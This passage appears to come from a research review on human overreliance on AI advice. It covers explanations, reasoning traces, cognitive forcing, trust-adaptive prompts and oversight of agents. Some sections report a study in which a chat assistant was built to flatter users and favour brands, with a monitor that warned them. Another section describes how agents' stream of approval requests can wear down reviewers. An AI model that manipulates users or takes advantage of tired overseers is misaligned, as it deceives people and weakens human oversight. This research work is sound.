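People who saw explanations often made better decisions than people working alone, and for years this seemed to show that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they ignored what the explanations said.

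Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

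The explanations did not significantly improve final accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted phrases supporting that answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the competence account predicts. Accuracy was no higher when a researcher picked the highlighted phrases, which is some evidence that better explanations would not have helped.

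Book reviews were an exception, because highlights raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong about them. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that a few obvious ones taught participants to ignore the AI.

They also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its doubtful advice less often, but their final answers did not improve. Like the people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they may have known that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. (A later section describes systems that show an explanation only when a person seems to trust the AI too much or too little.)

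### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people skip explanations when using them is too much work. Following an argument about a logic question can take as much effort as answering the question. On this view, people choose between accepting the advice, checking it and solving the problem alone by weighing the effort and likely reward of each. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the advice much easier than solving the problem.

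A simple calculation makes the idea more precise. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to a person who solves such problems with accuracy *h*, at a cost in effort of *s*. The AI is right on a share *a* of cases. Checking its advice costs *v* and always reveals whether it is right, and if it is wrong, the person solves the problem alone. Checking is then better than accepting everything if:

*v* < (1 − *a*) × (*h* × *B* − *s*)

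Suppose a right answer is worth $1, solving the problem takes 40 cents' worth of effort, and the person alone is right 80% of the time. If the AI is also right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worthwhile only if it takes less than 8 cents' worth of effort, a fifth of the effort of solving the problem. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit is 2 cents. So accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable, especially when the adviser is usually right.

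Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route. On small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information, but people had to trace every step themselves. These directions worked no better than showing the answer alone. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, they were willing to give up more of their pay for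 an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. The color change also hardly counts as an explanation, because software that could detect the illegal step could have rejected the route and looked for another.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations failed in the earlier experiment because the reviews were too easy to need them and the arguments about logic questions were too complicated. That is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact, and nobody had measured the effort involved. Mazes also differ from most other problems because every wrong route in these studies had a visible flaw, whereas a language model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

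### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many recent language models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of this trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces and summaries with explanations that a model wrote after the answer was fixed.

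Their participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation of the problems but could seldom solve them. Each saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each was correct and earned 25 cents for every good judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

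| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The figures for wrong answers also follow from two numbers the paper emphasises. People with the reasoning trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, so they accepted wrong answers on 27% of all problems. The AI was wrong on half the problems, so they accepted 54% of its wrong answers.

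The paper's abstract describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", and concludes that only two-sided arguments, for and against, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument partly fits this description, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. It helped people as much as the two-sided arguments did, measured by the difference between the two acceptance rates.

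Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, this share was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%), and lower with the trace (41.9%) or the one-sided argument (43.9%).

Two-sided arguments did have the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. Whether they are better than a trace depends on how often the AI is right. At 50% accuracy, the two come out about equal. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved in the same way, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with a trace and 66% with arguments on both sides, because the arguments against would make them reject more right answers. (Accepting everything would score 90%.)

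Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers when participants saw two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The evidence that traces raised acceptance of right answers is somewhat stronger but not conclusive. Participants also only had to judge whether an answer was right, not find the correct one.

The participants' ratings give some support to the competence account. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Clear traces evidently persuaded participants even when the answer was wrong, and a confusing trace was a fairly good sign of a wrong answer. Participants rated one-sided arguments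 as helpful most often, in 83% of cases compared with 57% for traces, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so the arguments could not show how the AI reached its answer.

### Links that few people opened

A link to a source lets people compare an answer with something the AI did not write. In the experiment that included the question about Brazil, Kim and colleagues gave each of 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers, along with the responses of a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

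| What Theta gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both. Adding links without explanations increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

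Adding an explanation to the links again raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Given these rates, people would do better with links alone if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, and better with links and an explanation if it were right more often. So a designer needs to know how accurate the system is before choosing.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any and about 20% for those who had no links. Since participants chose whether to click, those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful. Even so, 37% is low, given that the links were real and relevant and the pages were mostly accurate.

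Links also made people more confident. People rated their confidence at 4.9 out of 7 when Theta gave only a wrong answer, and at 5.4 when it added links. Kim and colleagues warn that links to poor or invented sources could mislead people by making an answer look more reliable. Something similar may have happened to the dermatology physicians who used CORA, since they usually gave up a right answer if they thought a citation supported the wrong one.

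The experiment also shows how often people overlook an error they could find just by reading the explanation. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. Another stated that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't either. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves.

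Some people read the explanations critically, but most people who were shown the evidence still accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which would make checking easier, as the blue route did in the mazes. This would not have helped with the other nine wrong explanations, which contained no contradictions.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

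Specialists should be better at judging an explanation in their own field. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

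The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than with a diagnosis alone, and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them to identify and correct the model's errors. Separating the cases by whether the model was right makes this less clear:

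| Format | Model's own accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the model's explanation was itself right or wrong.)

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave the diagnosis alone. The reasoning appears to reduce these errors only when compared with the list. Its advantage over the diagnosis alone seems to come from radiologists accepting right diagnoses slightly more often, and from the model being right on one more case in 20 when asked to reason step by step.

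Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the model's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis, but it showed no significant benefit in another, which used only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers note that this second analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, differences in individual skill could also have affected the results.

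The poor result for the list is surprising because doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Unlike the list, the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study gave reasons to doubt the AI's preferred answer.

### Describing a model's weaknesses in advance

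A developer can tell people beforehand what tends to go wrong, instead of explaining each answer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) had 418 people in the UK rate 15 predictions from a program that identifies melanoma, a type of skin cancer, in photographs. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the program. During the introduction, some participants saw no example predictions and others saw examples of confident or unconfident ones. One group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

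Participants who saw this disclosure rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples. The disclosure had no clear effect on overall trust in the system after adjustment for participants' initial trust in AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made little difference. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants the true diagnoses.

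Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's ratings and the program's actual performance. On average, the set of cases a person happened to see explained 31% of the variation in this gap for individual predictions, and the introduction explained only another 3%. They take this as a sign that people noticed how well the program was doing.

A simpler possibility is that people gave ratings of around 70 out of 100 whatever they saw. They would then look well calibrated on a set where the program did about that well and badly calibrated on the others. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which fits this interpretation better. Ventura and colleagues asked only for ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning about limitations would stop anyone from following bad advice.

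### Should developers give up on explanations?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that developers should stop using post-hoc explanations to calibrate users' trust. A separate method produces these explanations to make a model's decision understandable after the model has made it. Afroogh and colleagues accept that such methods can help developers find faults in a model.

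Their main argument is that if these explanations faithfully describe what a large neural network computed, they are too complicated for most users to understand. Simpler explanations leave out or misrepresent much of what happened, so they give people a false sense that they understand the system. Users usually can't tell when an explanation is wrong, and explanations tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where people need them most.

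They also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop includes the effect of the biased advice itself, so it doesn't show that the explanations lowered accuracy further.

Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to test AI systems and certify those that perform well, instead of explaining the models to users. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to use a system at all, but a certificate would only show how often the system is right, not whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

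The best answer to their main argument came three years earlier, in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They agree that most explanations fail to improve decisions, but they think the mistake is to explain the model. A person deciding on a single case needs evidence about the answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI works. The dilemma doesn't arise, because the highlighted sentence doesn't have to describe the model's computation.

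Highlighting the words that led an AI to classify a film review as positive doesn't show whether the classification is right. A critic may praise the special effects at length and then call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review to check.

If people can check every answer perfectly, even a very bad adviser can improve their accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could accept its right answers and solve the other problems without it, for a total of 10% + 0.9 × 80%, or 82%. Someone who is right half the time would improve to 55%. Wrong advice no longer lowers anyone's accuracy, so the break-even formula has no point at which the adviser starts to do harm. However, checking nine wrong answers for every right one would waste a lot of time.

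Fok and Weld also compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced this result. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

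### What people can check

Whether a person can check an explanation depends on the question as well as the format. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, in which the task is to find the nearest exit. A highlighted route to one exit proves that someone can reach it, but not that the other two are farther away. To check the answer, a person would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

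A flaw in an explanation also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and its route crosses a wall, there may be another route. People who reject every answer with a bad explanation will therefore reject some right ones. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists may have done this when they saw the ranked list. They followed right diagnoses 88% of the time when the explanation was right and 75% when the explanation was wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, however, a wrong explanation did not make them less likely to follow a right diagnosis.

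The person also needs enough knowledge to recognise a good answer. Anyone can see that a route crosses a wall, but judging an explanation of a cancer scan requires knowing where the organ is and what a tumour looks like. People who already know the answer, though, may not need an explanation. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they already knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without any explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged it correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone and 59% with a reasoning trace. Explanations may therefore help most when people can't work out the answer themselves but know enough to follow the reasoning.

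Even experts can be swayed by the wrong features of an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer and then saw two AI answers with explanations. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped them abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

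Many of the decisions people most want help with have no answer that anyone can check at the time. When a program predicts that a family will come to the attention of child-welfare services again, an explanation can list the earlier reports that raised the score. A caseworker can confirm that those reports exist, but not that the prediction is correct. For decisions like these, Afroogh and colleagues are right that someone has to test the system on many past cases, because no explanation of a single score can show whether that score is correct.

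## Making people answer first, pause or check

People often have the means to catch a wrong answer but don't use them. For example, most participants who received links from the fictional model Theta never opened one. Some designers therefore require users to think about the answer. This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the obvious diagnosis.

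With AI advisers, a forcing step usually takes one of three forms. The interface can make people answer before they see the advice, so that they don't anchor on it. It can delay the advice to give them time to form a view. Or it can hide the advice until they ask for it, on the theory that people read advice more carefully when they have requested it.

### Finding the carbohydrates in a meal

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three forms in an experiment that many later studies build on. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of cases it overlooked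 the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another. Participants could spot the omission by comparing the AI's list with the photo.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Some questions came with no AI, some with advice that appeared at once, and some with a forcing step, in which people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient. The "AI right" column can be calculated from the other two because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions.

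| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Advice with a forcing step | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing raised the share of people who caught the AI's error from 8% to 27%, and lowered the share who followed its wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. People who did neither chose a different wrong ingredient. Despite this large improvement, people still did far worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

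Overall accuracy hardly changed. Forcing seems to have lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right, which were three times as common as those where it was wrong. By the break-even formula, the AI had to be right about 56% of the time to help people who saw its advice at once, and about 45% of the time with a forcing step. So forcing reduces the harm from an AI that is often wrong, but doesn't necessarily make a fairly accurate one more useful.

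Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing steps, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting or asking.

### Who disliked it, and who gained

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. But on a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system frequently was only slightly lower on average with forcing (3.62) than without it (3.78), as was their trust (3.72 and 3.91). Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing interfaces more complex.

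The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlational. When people liked and trusted the system least, they did best on the cases it got wrong. Some of this correlation could arise because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mostly helped people who scored high. But when the AI was wrong, both halves improved by nearly the same amount at removing the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring half. A clear gap appeared only when participants also had to pick the best replacement, which few in either half managed. Success rose from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the low-scoring half.

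Among the half of participants who scored higher on enjoyment of thinking, being forced to think significantly reduced both their trust in the system and their wish to use it. The lower-scoring half's ratings did not fall significantly.

### Where forcing failed

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people who used recommendations from a biased AI to make decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the steps reduced the effect of the AI's bias, and this was particularly true among people with a low need for cognition.

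The most plausible reason is that these people had too little to check the advice against. A participant in the meal experiment could look at the plate again and see the bread that the AI had missed. But someone reading about a single psychiatric emergency may find no sign that the AI's recommendation is biased, however long they think, because detecting bias requires comparing what the AI recommends for similar patients from different groups.

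*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gives this explanation some support. In two studies with 264 and 210 people, participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Those who saw only part of the AI's working, and had to think through the rest, followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that showing the complete solution helped more. This suggests that effort was not what mattered most.

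In the heart-sound experiment, people who answered first did worse than the others once the AI was always wrong, perhaps partly because each disagreement made them doubt their own answer.

Answering first should prevent anchoring, but it protects only the person's first answer from the AI's influence. They can still abandon that answer once they see the AI's advice. A delay offers even less protection if the person simply waits for it to end. To find out which of these explanations is right, researchers would need to keep the forcing step the same and vary how much evidence people have for checking the advice.

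Changing the advice itself may work better in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an earlier experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending anything, their decisions stayed unbiased. (People who can ignore a bad system's flags can presumably ignore a good system's flags too.)

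### Adjusting to how much the user trusts the AI

Forcing people to think about every case wastes effort if they need the push only sometimes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed what the AI showed based on how much the user trusted it at that moment.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. The system then asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them, rather than estimating trust from their behaviour. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four possible diagnoses. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that exaggerated its confidence.

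Doctors' trust ratings predicted how they responded when the AI contradicted them. When it was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore intervened only at the extremes. If a person's last rating was below 5, the AI added a short argument for its answer. If it was above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong, or the interface made the person wait ten seconds before deciding.

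The abstract reports up to 38% less inappropriate reliance. That is the largest of three results, ranging from 9% to 38%, for showing supporting arguments to people with low trust. It covers only problems on which the person's trust was below 5 and their first answer differed from the AI's. The measure adds the share of wrong advice accepted to the share of right advice rejected, so it can be as high as 200%. A 38% reduction therefore doesn't mean 38% fewer wrong decisions. Accuracy on those problems improved by 10% to 19%.

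Showing reasons for doubt to people with high trust reduced the same measure by 19% to 36% and the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. A typical message gave reasons for the AI's diagnosis and then mentioned other possible diagnoses. Including the supporting reasons may be why people also seem to have rejected correct advice less often on at least one of the tasks.

Timing mattered, since doctors who saw a supporting argument on every problem were less accurate than those who never saw one. The ten-second pause helped laypeople with high trust, but a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help those with low trust.

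The interventions also helped when a real language model, the small Llama 3.1, gave the advice. When people's trust was low or high, their accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. They accepted wrong advice less often when their trust was high (42.4% instead of 56.4%) and rejected correct advice less often when their trust was low (44.4% instead of 65.1%).

One weakness is that the interventions could change people's trust, and therefore which later problems counted as moments of low or high trust. So even though the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the moments they compared may have involved different kinds of people and problems. Across all the problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, the reasons for doubt usually still helped, but less.

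This method would also be hard to use outside a laboratory. Few people would put up with a question about their trust after every decision, and most wouldn't know by then whether the advice had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session instead. Their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings, and no method was good at detecting when trust was very high or low, which the interventions depend on. They also concede that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much better than the user.

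### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

A nudge is gentler than a forcing step because it leaves people free to carry on as before. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to their trial with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

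When physicians in one group opened the recommendations, they first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, then a numeric rating and a coloured light beside the advice. Both were based on the average rating from three language models from different families. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry at Syfrah (2026), red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was at or above that level, and green that it was 100%, though a green light still came with a caution.

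Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This score averages all six cases, so it doesn't separate the cues' effect when the advice was wrong from their effect when it was right. The gain on the three cases with flawed advice would be about 15 points if the cues made no difference on the other three, and larger if the red and orange lights also discouraged physicians from following some good advice.

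The top diagnosis was worth up to 18 points, compared with two in the earlier trial, so a physician who accepted a planted wrong diagnosis would have lost a much larger share of the total score.

The light's task was probably easier in this trial than it would be in a hospital, because the other models were checking errors that the researchers had planted. When a language model makes its own mistake, others with similar training may make it too, and the light could then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis.

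### Conversations and plans

A person might need to stop and think many times during a chat or a long piece of work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chat assistant that manipulated them at set points, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation.

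People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations when they got no help, 53.7% when they got plain warnings, and 63.0% when the warning also required a written reply. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. This gives designers no reason to require a reply, though with 30 people in each group it doesn't show that the reply did harm. The figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't rule out that the warnings also put people off good ones.

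Many AI systems now write a plan before they carry out a task, which gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people who did writing tasks with AI. Before they could review the AI's draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out how the result would change if the AI altered a key step, and a third had to do both. A control group did neither.

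The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions brought no further benefit and may have been worse. But users rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a company that chose by user satisfaction would pick the less effective question.

This may be because people can compare an assumption with what they asked for. If a plan for summarising product reviews assumes that every review is about the latest model, the user may know at once that this is false. A what-if question is about a plan nobody has proposed, and the user can answer it well without finding anything wrong with the real plan.

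### Agents that wear down their reviewers

An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files or sending messages, and may ask for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this arrangement damages the abilities users need to oversee the agent. Users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent also lose the skill they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same irony in industrial automation in 1983, arguing that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

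Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. Tired reviewers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training may favour such plans, which then get even less scrutiny.

The paper's remedies include several forcing steps, such as having people record a decision before seeing the agent's. But a forcing question on every request would worsen fatigue, so other proposals ask less of people. Developers could define what an agent may do without permission, let software check whatever it can verify, and group related actions for a single review. Employers could rotate reviewers, schedule regular work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether anyone notices. The paper notes that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

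The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Much of its evidence comes from people who used AI to write or learn, which differs from reviewing an agent's work. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, it replies that a search engine only returns results, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. That is a good reason to think reviewing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people won't get better at it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap in the evidence, as most research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or of conceptual argument.

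### Whether checking builds skill

If people lose skills they don't use, checking an AI's work might preserve some of those skills. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) develops this idea for a narrow situation in which people judge whether evidence supports a claim while seeing an AI assistant's verdict, then read a correct explanation from another source.

Suppose someone claims that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial involved trained athletes. The assistant correctly replies that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy that verdict or try to apply the rule behind it, by asking whether the people in the trial are the people the claim is about. Trattner counts only the attempt to apply the rule as a check, even if the person applies it wrongly, and predicts that copying will have little lasting effect.

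In the model, people check less as the assistant seems more reliable. Their estimate of its reliability is:

perceived reliability = (*k* × *s* + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *s* is the reliability people were told to expect, *k* is how many observed verdicts count as much as that statement in their estimate, and *m* of the *n* verdicts so far were right. Someone with a *k* of 10 who was told to expect 90% and then sees 20 right verdicts in a row will estimate the assistant's reliability at about 97%.

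Each check adds one unit of strength to the rule in memory, and reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit, *ε*. If *q* is the chance that a person checks, the average gain per claim is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *ε*. With an *ε* of 0.1, someone who checks 60% of claims gains 0.64 units per claim on average, and someone who checks 20% gains 0.28.

People could therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know can be wrong. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. The difference should disappear if people can't do the task without checking, for example if they must say which change to the trial would alter the verdict.

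Nobody has yet tested these predictions on people. Trattner's simulations show what follows from the assumptions but not whether the assumptions are true. Trattner proposes experiments that could determine this.

Earlier studies that Trattner cites fit the general idea. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. But a study by Gajos and Mamykina gives less reason to hope that answering first will preserve skill. Participants judged the nutrients in meals, and those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than those who were only told whether they were right. People did learn when the AI explained the relevant facts and left the decision to them.

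Trattner's theory doesn't cover that case, because the AI gave both the recommendation and the explanation. It also doesn't cover most people who review agents, since they seldom get an independent explanation of what they should have noticed.

### What it costs to catch one more error

The results of the meal experiment allow a rough estimate of what forcing costs. Compared with advice shown at once, a forcing step raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with better and worse advisers, and the forcing step were a 30-second wait, each additional error caught would cost:

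| AI accuracy | Questions with a forcing step | Total waiting time | Right decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 5 minutes | 0.3 |
| 75% | 21 | 11 minutes | 0.8 |
| 95% | 105 | 53 minutes | 5 |

Forcing has little downside when the adviser is wrong half the time. When the adviser is right 95% of the time, forcing does more harm than good unless accepting a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as rejecting a right one, even without counting almost an hour of waiting. Accepting a wrong answer could easily be that much worse when a face match might lead to an arrest, but that is unlikely when someone is choosing what to eat. The loss of 5 points is uncertain because it comes from small differences between rounded averages.

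The table leaves out the effects of annoyance. People who dislike a forcing step may stop using the system or learn to click through the step without thinking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would avoid most of the delay and keep most of the benefit of good advice, but it would require a system that can predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

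## Withholding advice and routing cases between person and model

If developers could predict which of an AI's answers are likely to be wrong, they could withhold those answers instead of showing them after a pause or with a warning. Several designs work roughly this way, so users make only part of the decision about when to rely on the AI.

With abstention, the system gives no advice on some cases and the person decides them alone. Researchers often call this deferral when the system tells the person it is leaving the case to them. A prediction set is a short list of possible answers, built to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. Routing sends each case to either the person or the AI, and whichever receives it makes the decision.

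### Advising on half the cases

The invented person from the break-even example is right 75% of the time alone, 92% of the time after right advice and 45% of the time after wrong advice. With an AI that is right on 60% of cases, this person gets 73.2% of cases right (0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 45%), which is worse than the 75% they get alone.

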